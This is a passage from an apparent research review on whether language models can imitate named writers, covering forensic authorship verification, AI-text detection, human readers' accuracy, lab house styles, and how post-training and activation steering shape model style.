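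They tried four kinds of prompt. The simplest was a one-sentence instruction. In another, GPT-4o first wrote its own detailed instructions for imitating the person. A third told it to act as an expert mimic and gave it a checklist that included punctuation, rare words and misspellings. In the most elaborate, GPT-4o drafted three plans, voted on them, wrote five versions from the winning plan and voted again.

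### What a likelihood ratio means

Zeng and Nini report their results as likelihood ratios, a standard way to express the strength of forensic evidence. A verification method gives a score for how similar the disputed text is to the person's known writing. The ratio compares how probable that score is under two explanations:

likelihood ratio = P(score | the named person wrote it) / P(score | someone else wrote it)

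Suppose an email gets a score that occurs in 4% of comparisons between two texts by the same person and in 20% of comparisons between texts by different people. The ratio is 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2, so the score is five times as probable if someone other than the supposed author wrote the email.

The linguist supplies this ratio, and the court combines it with the other evidence to judge how likely the email is to be genuine. If the other evidence had made the odds 3 to 1 that the email was genuine, the new odds are 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 to 1, or a probability of about 38%.

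Zeng and Nini use the logarithm of the ratio. A positive value is evidence that the named person wrote the text, a negative value is evidence that someone else did, and a value near zero is inconclusive.

The ratio also depends on who "someone else" is. The scores for different authors normally come from people who weren't trying to imitate anyone. Suppose a score occurs in 10% of genuine comparisons, 1% of comparisons with strangers and 20% of comparisons with skilled forgeries. The ratio is 10 if the alternative is a stranger, which strongly favours the named person, but 0.5 if the alternative is a forger, which slightly favours the forger. A high ratio from an ordinary verification method therefore doesn't rule out a good imitation.

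### Rejected more readily than strangers

GPT-4o mostly failed. The vast majority of the log ratios were negative, whichever prompt it received, and no prompt was consistently better than the one-sentence instruction. Zeng and Nini report average strengths of evidence, and changes from each method's usual performance, instead of one overall rejection rate. The six methods differed in how they responded:

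| Method | What it compares | Response to the imitations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N-gram tracing | Shared sequences of nine characters | Mostly rejected them, on email more often than strangers' texts |
| Ranking-Based Impostors | Whether the text is closer to the target than to similar writers | Mostly rejected them, but slightly less often than strangers' texts |
| LambdaG | Grammar, with content words masked | Mostly rejected them, but slightly less often than strangers' texts |
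| AdHominem | Output of a network that processes characters, words and sentences | Often inconclusive |
| LUAR | Style embeddings | Rejected them more often than strangers' texts |
| STAR | Style embeddings | Rejected them more often than strangers' texts, and with stronger evidence |

Oddly, imitations were easier to reject than texts by people who weren't trying to imitate the target. The difference was largest for LUAR on email, which rejected imitations 69% more often than it rejected emails by the wrong person. Since LUAR can't have rejected more than 100% of the imitations, it rejected at most 59% of the emails by the wrong person (1 / 1.69). The difference is so large partly because LUAR was bad at distinguishing one Enron employee from another.

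Zeng and Nini attribute the rest to the imitations' more varied wording. They measured how many different words each text used, how evenly it used them, and how far a compression program could shrink it. By all three measures, GPT-4o's imitations were more varied than the real authors' writing in every genre. People repeat their favourite words and phrases, and n-gram tracing depends on that repetition.

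This is consistent with the earlier finding that models' prose is too predictable, because variety and predictability are different measures. A person might write "nice" four times in an email where a model writes "nice", "lovely", "great" and "wonderful". The model's version is more varied, but another language model may still give each of those words a high probability at that point in the text.

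LUAR and STAR may therefore have been acting partly as AI-text detectors, as Zeng and Nini suggest. If so, their rejections are weaker evidence that GPT-4o missed each person's habits. LambdaG is more informative on that question because it ignores content words. It rejected most imitations, but it did slightly worse on them than on strangers' texts in all three genres. GPT-4o may have picked up a little of each person's grammar, or its own grammar may be neutral enough to be harder to rule out.

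Another explanation is possible because all the imitations in a genre are rewrites of one person's text, and GPT-4o may have kept some of that person's habits. A source text with an unusually wide vocabulary would also make every rewrite look varied. Using several source texts per genre would show how much the choice of source affects the results.

The result also seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that their verification network accepted nearly all of Gemini's imitation emails. But that network was probably too lenient to be a useful test.

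Zeng and Nini tested a 2024 model and an unsophisticated forger. Alperin, Leekha and colleagues report in *Masks and mimicry* (2025) that more deliberate attacks have fooled some verification systems. Zeng and Nini also removed emojis, routine email greetings and stretched spellings such as "sooo" before running the tests. These habits are among the easiest to copy, and a relative might well notice them first, so a message that fails forensic tests could still deceive its recipient.

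### Detecting machine text

Desai and colleagues, who had models name the writers of unseen texts, also asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text. They used 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the texts written entirely by AI, the same share as Pangram 4.1. Gemini wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 English texts known to be by people, and Pangram flagged one or none (the paper gives both figures).

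Because false alarms are so rare, a positive result is very strong evidence. For Gemini, the likelihood ratio is 0.97 divided by 1/9,687, or about 9,400. One error is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, but even if the true rate were nearly six times as high, the ratio would be around 1,700.

The difference between detectors is clearer on a smaller sample of 860 documents that all the models processed. The last column covers texts in which a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote, rewrote or polished the prose.

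| Detector | Human texts labelled human | AI texts labelled AI | Human ideas in AI prose, labelled AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 96.5% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 95.8% | 77.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 98.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6% | 96.5% | 78.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 98.7% | 95.1% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.6% | 89.5% | 53.4% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 100% | 96.5% | not scored |

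In a batch of 1,000 essays of which AI wrote 50, DeepSeek's model would flag about 45 of the 50 but also wrongly flag about 137 of the 950 that students wrote. At the rates in the larger test, Gemini would flag 48 or 49 of the AI essays and probably none of the students' essays.

The last column is the most relevant to imitations, because Zeng and Nini's forgeries were also human texts that a model had rewritten. The best detectors miss about a fifth of these texts. Some of the misses are understandable, since Desai and colleagues count a text as AI prose however little the model changed, and in one set of light edits it typically changed 2% of the words. They didn't score Pangram on these texts because it uses a stricter definition of AI editing.

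An old date probably does little to help an imitation of a dead writer pass as human. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date before 2022. When it made this argument about AI prose based on human ideas, its accuracy dropped from 80% to 35%. But replacing every year with 2026 in 190 dated documents changed no more of its verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did, so it probably used the dates more to justify its verdicts than to reach them.

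The models classified 1,000 news articles published after all the models' release dates. Of the articles that Pangram labelled human, the models labelled between 0.5% and 5% as AI. Nobody can check who wrote those articles, so some of the disagreements may be Pangram's errors.

These collections mostly contain ordinary AI writing, which doesn't try to sound like anyone in particular. Desai and colleagues cite a July 2026 analysis by the research group Epoch AI. According to its title, detectors sometimes miss AI text that imitates real authors.

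### Picking the real continuation

Given the opening of a text and two continuations, one real and one by a model, identifying the real one combines verification and detection. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) tested this on 600 openings of 500 words. GPT-4o and Llama 70B Instruct each continued every opening in the same style for another 500 words. One method chose the continuation whose style embedding was closer to the opening's. The other asked GPT-4o which continuation was by the original author. Guessing would be right half the time.

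| Correct choices | Embedding, GPT-4o's text | GPT-4o as judge, its own text | Embedding, Llama's text | GPT-4o as judge, Llama's text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All genres | 82% | 68% | 81% | 85% |
| Fiction | 70% | 96% | 67% | 100% |
| Academic | 55% | 73% | 55% | 87% |
| News | 84% | 67% | 88% | 85% |
| Blogs | 85% | 69% | 85% | 95% |
| TV and film scripts | 95% | 68% | 88% | 91% |
| Podcast transcripts | 100% | 33% | 100% | 50% |

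The embedding has no information about which texts machines wrote. Its score of about 80% means that the author's next page was closer in style to the opening than the model's attempt in about four-fifths of cases, and the model's attempt was closer in the rest. On academic articles the two were nearly level. Choosing between two texts is also easier than judging one alone, because it needs no threshold.

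GPT-4o was much worse at telling the real text from its own continuations than from Llama's, and Abbas suggests that it tends to mistake its own prose for human writing. On podcasts it was wrong two times in three, too often to be chance. It may have classified the hesitations and loose grammar of real speech as machine errors and chosen its own tidier version instead.

GPT-4o may have scored so well on fiction partly because it remembered how some of the stories continued. They came from Project Gutenberg, a free library of old books that language models have very probably trained on. GPT-4o is also a weak judge by current standards. On the prose question in Desai and colleagues' 860-document test, it averaged 55% across the different combinations of human and AI writing, while Fable 5.2 scored 94%. A current model might beat the embedding in every genre.

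### Human readers

People are much worse than the best software at detecting AI writing. In *Bot or not* (2026), Sears and Weisberg of Villanova University gave 905 people two short stories on the same theme, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and asked which was which. Overall, they did no better than chance. People who said they knew a lot about AI did better, but those who said they knew a lot about literature didn't.

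MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* gives separate figures for the two experiments, about 40% and 52%. If the participants were split roughly evenly, 40% is far below what guessing would produce, so many readers must have noticed a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Another part of the study suggests why. 1,682 people each read one of six stories, and on average they rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing, but gave higher ratings when they believed a person had written the story. Readers who expect people to write better than machines will tend to attribute the story they think is better to the person. With so few stories, though, one misleading pair could also have had a large effect.

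In this study, ChatGPT wrote ordinary stories rather than imitating named authors, and the readers had no genuine writing for comparison. The study therefore shows that readers struggle to spot machine writing, but not that they would mistake an imitation of Hemingway for his own work. The Dennett experts, who knew his work well, picked out his real answers more often than expected by chance.

Results for other kinds of writing vary. In Loth, Kappes and Pahl's *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people could not reliably distinguish machine-written news from human news. Participants in *A moral Turing test* (2026), who judged short justifications for choices, consistently beat chance but were right less than 75% of the time.

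Abbas describes an experiment closer to the forged emails. In *IMPersona* (2025), Shi and colleagues had models use people's real message histories to impersonate them in text conversations with their acquaintances. The best predictors of whether an acquaintance would notice were how often the two normally texted and whether the acquaintance had used AI before. So familiarity with AI helps people spot an imitation, as does familiarity with the person being imitated.

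### When an imitation is easiest to detect

The length of the text matters because evidence from a writer's habits multiplies. If Hamilton and Madison each used "upon" at a constant rate, a text of L words without it would favour Madison by

e^(2.83 × L / 1,000)

That is nearly 300 to 1 for an essay of 2,000 words, 4 to 1 for 500 words and only 1.3 to 1 for 100 words. An examiner combines many such habits, but a single text message contains few of them. Longer texts also make it easier to name the writer. Fable 5.2 named the right writer for 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, although the groups were small and the longer stories may have been by better-known writers.

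People's writing styles differ more in some genres than in others. Zeng and Nini's methods rejected imitation tweets most firmly and imitation emails least firmly. Office emails follow shared conventions, so colleagues write alike and an imitator has fewer personal habits to match. Shared conventions may also explain why Abbas's embedding failed on academic articles.

An examiner can measure a person's habits more accurately with more of their genuine writing. In 2,000 words, Hamilton would use "upon" about six times, give or take two or three, so an examiner could easily estimate his rate at 2 or 4 per 1,000 words instead of 3. With 100,000 words, the typical error falls to about 0.2 per 1,000. Extra samples helped prompted models very little in the study of everyday writers, so a large archive mainly helps the examiner when the imitation comes from a prompted model.

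Fine-tuning removes much of that advantage, because the imitator can then learn from the whole archive too. It also makes machine-written text harder to detect. Pangram missed nearly all the fine-tuned passages in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, though they used an earlier version than Pangram 4.1. If LUAR and STAR rejected GPT-4o's forgeries partly because the forgeries sounded machine-written, fine-tuning could make those methods less reliable too. Zeng and Nini did not test fine-tuned models. A good next test would be to run LambdaG on the fine-tuned imitations of novelists, because it compares grammar and would have whole books of genuine writing to work with, although each imitation is only about 450 words long.

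## The models' own style and where it comes from

GPT-4o's forged emails may have failed partly because they sounded like GPT-4o. A house style is a recognisable style shared by the outputs of one model or one lab's models. House styles count against the simulator account if they come from pretraining, but if post-training adds them, a base model might still be able to write in the voices of many different people.

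### Naming the lab behind a text

Desai and colleagues, who had models name human authors, also tested them on machine-written text. They collected short stories, news articles and op-eds by 34 models from 11 labs, using 25 prompts for each genre. They then asked five recent models to name the lab and the model behind each text, without a list of candidates.

| Detector | Right lab, texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Right lab, texts from the other eight labs | Exact model, all texts |
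| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0% |

The two weakest detectors mostly answered OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three almost always identified texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI correctly, but they may also have named those labs for texts from elsewhere. Judging by the overall scores, about 38% of the texts came from the three labs. If Opus 5.5 attributed every text it misidentified from outside the three labs to one of them, its answers naming those labs were right only about 43% of the time. Still, the three labs' texts must differ for a detector to tell them apart 98% of the time.

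Opus 5.5 recognised the labs behind GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, though both models came out after it did, so a lab's style seems to carry over from one version to the next. It was much worse at naming the exact version, which it got right for about half the texts by the three models released before mid-2025 and none of the texts by the 24 models released in 2026.

One lab's style can also turn up in another lab's model. The three best detectors named Claude as the source of at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. They did the same with GLM-5.3, from Zhipu. Yet Fable 5.2 had correctly named Moonshot for 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6, the two versions before K3. A likely cause is distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has accused both labs of doing this with Claude.

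The detectors might instead default to Claude whenever they don't recognise a text. Desai and colleagues think this accounts for most of the other open-weight texts that the detectors credited to Claude, because their explanations for those texts cite few of Claude's typical traits. For Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, however, all three detectors cited the same dry wit that they found in Claude's texts. A separate stylometric analysis found the same shift. If distillation is the cause, a model can learn a house style from examples, much as fine-tuning gave GPT-4o something of a novelist's style.

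The detectors' explanations give a rough profile of each big lab:

| Lab | Typical prose | Typical punctuation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Hedged claims, open mention of gaps in the evidence, aphorisms | Curly quotation marks, no comma before the last item of a list |
| Anthropic | Charity towards opposing views, dry wit, quiet endings | Spaces around dashes |
| Google | Stacked adjectives, intensifiers, clichés, invented sources and quotations in news | A mixture of curly and straight quotation marks |

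The three detectors largely agree on these profiles, although Fable 5.2 and Argon cite punctuation more than twice as often as Opus 5.5 does. But a detector that has already attributed a text to Claude may be more likely to report dry wit in it, and all three may have been trained on the same online commentary about how chatbots write. Some of their accuracy could also come from typography, as may be true of the classifiers that sorted the imitated Amazon reviews. Repeating the test with uniform quotation marks and dashes would show how much typography contributes.

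### Stories that cluster by model

A simple count of common words also reveals a model's style. O'Sullivan (2025), in *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing*, applied Burrows' Delta to 250 short stories by crowdworkers, 80 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 50 by Llama 3 70B. Every story followed one of two prompts, in which somebody falls in love with an artificial human. Based on the 100 most common words, each model's stories clustered tightly, while the human stories spread widely. GPT-4's cluster was tighter than GPT-3.5's, and a few of GPT-3.5's stories were among the human ones.

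The human stories came from many people, and 80 stories on one theme by a single author might cluster as tightly as a model's. But the tight clustering is evidence against the idea that a chatbot draws a new writer from the population each time it is asked for a story. If it did, its stories should have been about as scattered as the crowdworkers'.

Some of the scatter is probably noise, though. The prompt limited people to 150 to 500 words. A word that makes up 1% of someone's writing appears about three times in a 300-word story, give or take 1.7, so two stories by one person can easily differ a lot in how often they use many of the 100 words. If the human stories were shorter than the models' stories, that alone would make them look more varied.

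### Alike and still recognisable

Some research suggests that models from different labs give similar answers to open-ended requests. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 such requests, which were based on what real chatbot users had asked. They measured the similarity of the answers with an embedding, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's own answers to the request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

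Two descriptions of iPhone cases will resemble each other whoever writes them, so a similarity of 0.8 may be less striking than it sounds. Jiang and colleagues compare it only with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. For a fairer baseline, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real repetition remains. Neither study collected human answers to the same requests, so it is unclear how much of that repetition is peculiar to machines.

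Schaeffer and colleagues also reexamined the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues had asked for a metaphor about time and reported two visible groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In a new sample of 750 answers from 15 models, the river was the one dominant idea, appearing in 80.5% of answers. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, and the long tail of rarer ideas included sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

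These results are compatible with the lab-naming test because the embedding Jiang and colleagues used mainly measures meaning, while a detector can also use wording and punctuation. Two models may both call time a river, but one may use curly apostrophes and the other straight ones.

Models can also be close together in style and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that two models differ in their average sentence length by one standard deviation, measured across the texts of a single model. From sentence length alone, a classifier would pick the right model 69% of the time. Now suppose they differ by the same amount on 16 habits that vary independently. Taken together, the gap is:

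√(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √16 = 4 standard deviations

The classifier would now be right 98% of the time. Human writers might differ from one another by five or ten of these standard deviations on every habit, so the two models would look nearly identical by comparison. The more uniform each model's output is, the smaller the difference a detector needs to tell them apart. That may be why the imitated Amazon reviews clustered by model on Gupta and Ishihara's map of the texts, even though the models were imitating 100 different people.

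Labs' styles probably differ in fairly small habits of writing. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* measured the outputs of 16 models on six broad dimensions, such as how narrative or how abstract a text is. Models from the same company usually didn't group together. Most of the models differed from the human texts in the same direction, for example by spelling out references that a person would leave to the context. These were older models continuing existing texts, though, and labs' styles may have become more distinct since then.

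### Llama before and after post-training

Models from different labs are pretrained on much of the same web text, which could make them write alike even without post-training. The clearest way to separate the effects of the two stages is to compare a base model with its post-trained version, since both had the same pretraining.

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3 in two sizes. They also tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, for which no base model was available. They used 12,000 human texts, from podcast transcripts to academic articles. They gave each model about 500 words of a text and asked it to write 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared the result with the next 500 words of the original on 66 features, most of them grammatical.

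GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people did. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It also used 2.1 times as many nominalisations, nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction" from "destroy". All the post-trained models shared this dense, noun-heavy style, with participial clauses at two to five times the human rate. The Llama base models used these features at rates much closer to human ones. Larger models had much the same habits as smaller ones.

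The words that each model overused most, compared with people, show the same split:

| Model | Most overused words, with how many times the human rate |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | camaraderie (162), tapestry (155), intricate (119) |
| Llama 3 70B, post-trained | unease (63), palpable (47), continuation (29) |
| Llama 3 70B, base | bananas (31), paperback (30), bam (26) |

"Tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's texts, across genres. "Continuation" is on the list partly because Llama's answers sometimes began by introducing the text as a continuation. The base models' overused words look more accidental, since base models tend to get stuck repeating themselves. The smaller one overused "Deborah" largely because a single text contained the name 308 times.

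A simple classifier could tell most models' texts from human ones 93 to 98% of the time, but only about 75% of the time for the base models. Guessing would be right half the time. A more flexible classifier, which could use combinations of features, did better on the base models too, so even the base models don't write exactly like people.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* reached a similar result with the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. It measured how far a model's continuations shifted from the real ones on each dimension and divided this by the standard error of the shift between the two halves of the human texts. The overall score combines the six results:

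B = √(b₁² + b₂² + … + b₆²)

A low score means the model stayed close to the original style. The base version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest score of any model, and its average shift was about as large as the ordinary shift between two halves of a human text. The post-trained version did worse and failed completely on some texts, which all ended up at nearly the same point on two of the dimensions.

The two versions received slightly different input. The base model continued the text without being told to, while the post-trained one needed an instruction, because otherwise it tended to summarise or review the passage. Instructions can change a model's style considerably. When the researchers added OpenAI's long system prompt for ChatGPT, GPT-3.5's continuations shifted a lot and came to resemble those of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Part of a chatbot's house style may therefore come from instructions that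 its users never see.

Recent base models may also have picked up chatbot style, since the web they learn from now contains so much chatbot writing. The researchers therefore included davinci-002, an OpenAI base model that predates this problem. It also stayed close to the human texts, particularly in leaving references to be understood from context, which most other models failed to do.

### Less variety after post-training

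A post-trained model could match people's average rates and still produce less varied text than they do. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, measured variety directly. They had models write the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles from the headline and the first three words, then classified the grammatical constructions in each sentence. One of their measures is the Shannon index:

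H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of construction i among all constructions. A writer who used only two constructions would score 0.69 if they used both equally often, and 0.33 if they used one nine times as often as the other. Human journalists were the most varied, base models from 2023 came next, and newer post-trained models were the least varied. The newer models tended to avoid names, dates and measurements, which Gude and colleagues suggest was a way to avoid stating anything false.

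This is weaker evidence than the Llama comparison because the two groups contain different models, with different training data and prompts. The 2023 base models also didn't match the journalists on every measure, since they were more varied on a finer classification of word types.

Gude and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of the base models' news texts, in which human writers differed more from one another than from any model. Each model looked like an average writer. This is consistent with the single-voice account, but also with a mixture of distinct voices, because averaging over many texts hides the difference, as it does with the pooled essays of Hamilton and Madison.

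*Narrative Flattening* (2026) compares one family of models at four stages: before post-training, after training on example answers, after training on preferences between answers, and after reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. It reports that post-training narrows the range of themes, emotions and styles in the models' fiction. It also cites an earlier finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback leaves a model's output less diverse than training on examples does.

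The mathematics of reward training shows how a mild preference among graders can become a strong habit. Such training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Its ideal result is then:

P(text after training) ∝ P(text before training) × e^(reward / β)

A smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose that a base model ends 10% of its stories with a hopeful moral, and that graders give those stories a reward 0.5 higher than the rest. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a moral by e⁵, or about 148. The odds rise from 1:9 to about 16:1, so 94% of the stories now end with a moral. The base model already produced these endings, but as one writer's habit among many. Each lab uses its own graders, rules and example answers, so each lab's models could end up with a different set of exaggerated habits.

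The similarity between models' outputs may still begin in the base models, where *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) looks for its origin. The comparisons of Llama show that post-training adds a great deal to the house style, but the base models' texts also differed from human ones. Neither study tested whether two labs' base models can be told apart.

### Base models as simulated people

Researchers increasingly use language models to stand in for people in surveys and chatbot tests, usually by instructing an assistant to play a user. In *User Simulation via Language Models*, a Berkeley doctoral dissertation, Kang (2026) argues that using an assistant this way is a mistake, and that many reported failures of language models to behave like people are specific to assistants. The argument starts from the mixture formula set out earlier.

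Kang compared base models of 7 to 24 billion weights with their own post-trained versions. The models received the start of a real conversation and wrote the next message by a human participant. A perfect match with people would show up as about equal losses on both kinds of message. For Reddit conversations, the losses were:

| Model | Loss on its own messages | Loss on human messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
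| Mistral Small 24B, base | 2.85 | 2.37 |
| Mistral Small 24B, post-trained | 2.35 | 2.60 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 3.05 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 1.19 | 4.45 |

The post-trained version of Qwen3 assigned very high probability to its own writing and very low probability to human writing. The gap of 3.26 means that its own tokens typically got about 26 times the probability of human ones (e^3.26). Post-training changed Mistral in the same direction but much less, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how a lab post-trains its model.

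For the base models, by contrast, their own messages were harder to predict than real ones, by a factor of about 1.6 per token. Perhaps an odd word that comes up by chance leads to odder ones, as with "Deborah". On a collection of conversations in which people planned things together, the gap between the two was much smaller for both base models.

Kang also compared the models' messages with the real ones using MAUVE, a score that reaches 1 when two collections of text are statistically indistinguishable. The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit and on two collections of messages people had sent to chatbots. The post-trained versions scored substantially lower.

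These scores are impressive, but MAUVE compares all the model's messages with all the people's. A model could therefore score well by reproducing the overall mix of voices, even if its speaker in many conversations sounded nothing like the real one. The assistants also received only a short instruction to continue the conversation as the user, and a fuller prompt might have improved their scores.

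In tandem modelling, one of Kang's arrangements, a base model writes several candidate messages and an assistant picks one without changing it. The chosen messages scored about as high on MAUVE as the base models' own. An experimenter could use the same arrangement to imitate one person, by having a base model write ten versions and using a style embedding to find the one closest to that person's real texts. The experimenter would need a different embedding to evaluate that version, since it was chosen for scoring well on the first.

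### The Assistant Axis

If the house style belongs to the Assistant, it might be possible to find that character inside the network and weaken it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Assistant Axis* with the post-trained models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Lu and colleagues wrote prompts for 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. Each model answered 240 questions in each role under five prompts, which made 1,200 answers per role. One question was "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" While a model writes, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations from a middle layer over all the answers in which the model actually played the role. This gave them one list per role, which they could compare like style embeddings.

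They then used principal component analysis, the method that separated Baum from Thompson, to find the main ways in which the roles differed. In all three models, the most important direction ran from roles such as bard and ghost at one end to evaluator and consultant at the other. The models' ordinary answers, with no role to play, lay close to the consultant's end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as a simple difference:

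Assistant Axis = average activations as the Assistant − average activations over all the roles

Steering means adding a multiple of this axis to the activations at every token while the model writes. When the researchers steered slightly away from the Assistant, the models were more likely to fully adopt other identities. A model asked to be a lawyer might normally say it is a language model that can give legal advice, but after steering it was more likely to speak simply as a lawyer. When they steered further, the models often wrote in a mystical, theatrical style. Steering towards the Assistant made them more helpful and harmless.

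The axis seems to draw on something the model had before post-training. When Lu and colleagues ran the role-played answers through Gemma's base model, the main directions were nearly the same. The post-trained version had written those answers, so this shows only that the base model registers the differences between them when it reads, which is easier than producing them. Steering a base model along the axis also made it favour helpful human characters, such as consultants and coaches, over spiritual ones. Both results fit the persona selection model, in which post-training selects a character from those learned in pretraining. Lu and colleagues also describe the Assistant as an amalgamation of many character types, in line with the earlier suggestion that the default voice is a blend.

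The axis is promising for imitation but may miss much of what stylometry measures. The difference between a ghost and a consultant is much coarser than the difference between two essayists in their use of "upon". The directions that separate the roles account for only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chatbot answers. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax, and habits of syntax are a large part of an author's style. A steered model might therefore drop the Assistant's identity but keep its participial clauses. The theatrical manner at strong settings suggests that the opposite of the Assistant is another recognisable voice, no closer to an ordinary person's. Nobody seems to have measured whether mild steering brings an imitation closer to its target.

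### Evidence from assistants only

Most of the evidence that models imitate individuals badly comes from post-trained models, so it can't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. Alsadhan, for example, deliberately tested the finished chatbots that users meet.

No published experiment appears to have compared imitations of the same named people by a base model and its post-trained version with those people's actual writing. The continuation test with Llama 3.1 comes closest, but it measured only average shifts over many texts.

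The experiment would not be hard to set up. A base model can't follow an instruction to review a coffee grinder in someone's style, but it can continue a page of that person's reviews, each headed with the product's name, that ends with the heading "Coffee grinder". The post-trained model could receive the same page, once with an instruction and once without, to separate the effect of the weights from that of the prompt. Each model's reviews would then be compared with those of all 100 reviewers. If the base model's reviews were closest to the right person's and the post-trained model's weren't, post-training would be the cause of the failure. If both models failed, the problem would more likely lie in pretraining, or in how little a few reviews reveal about their writer.
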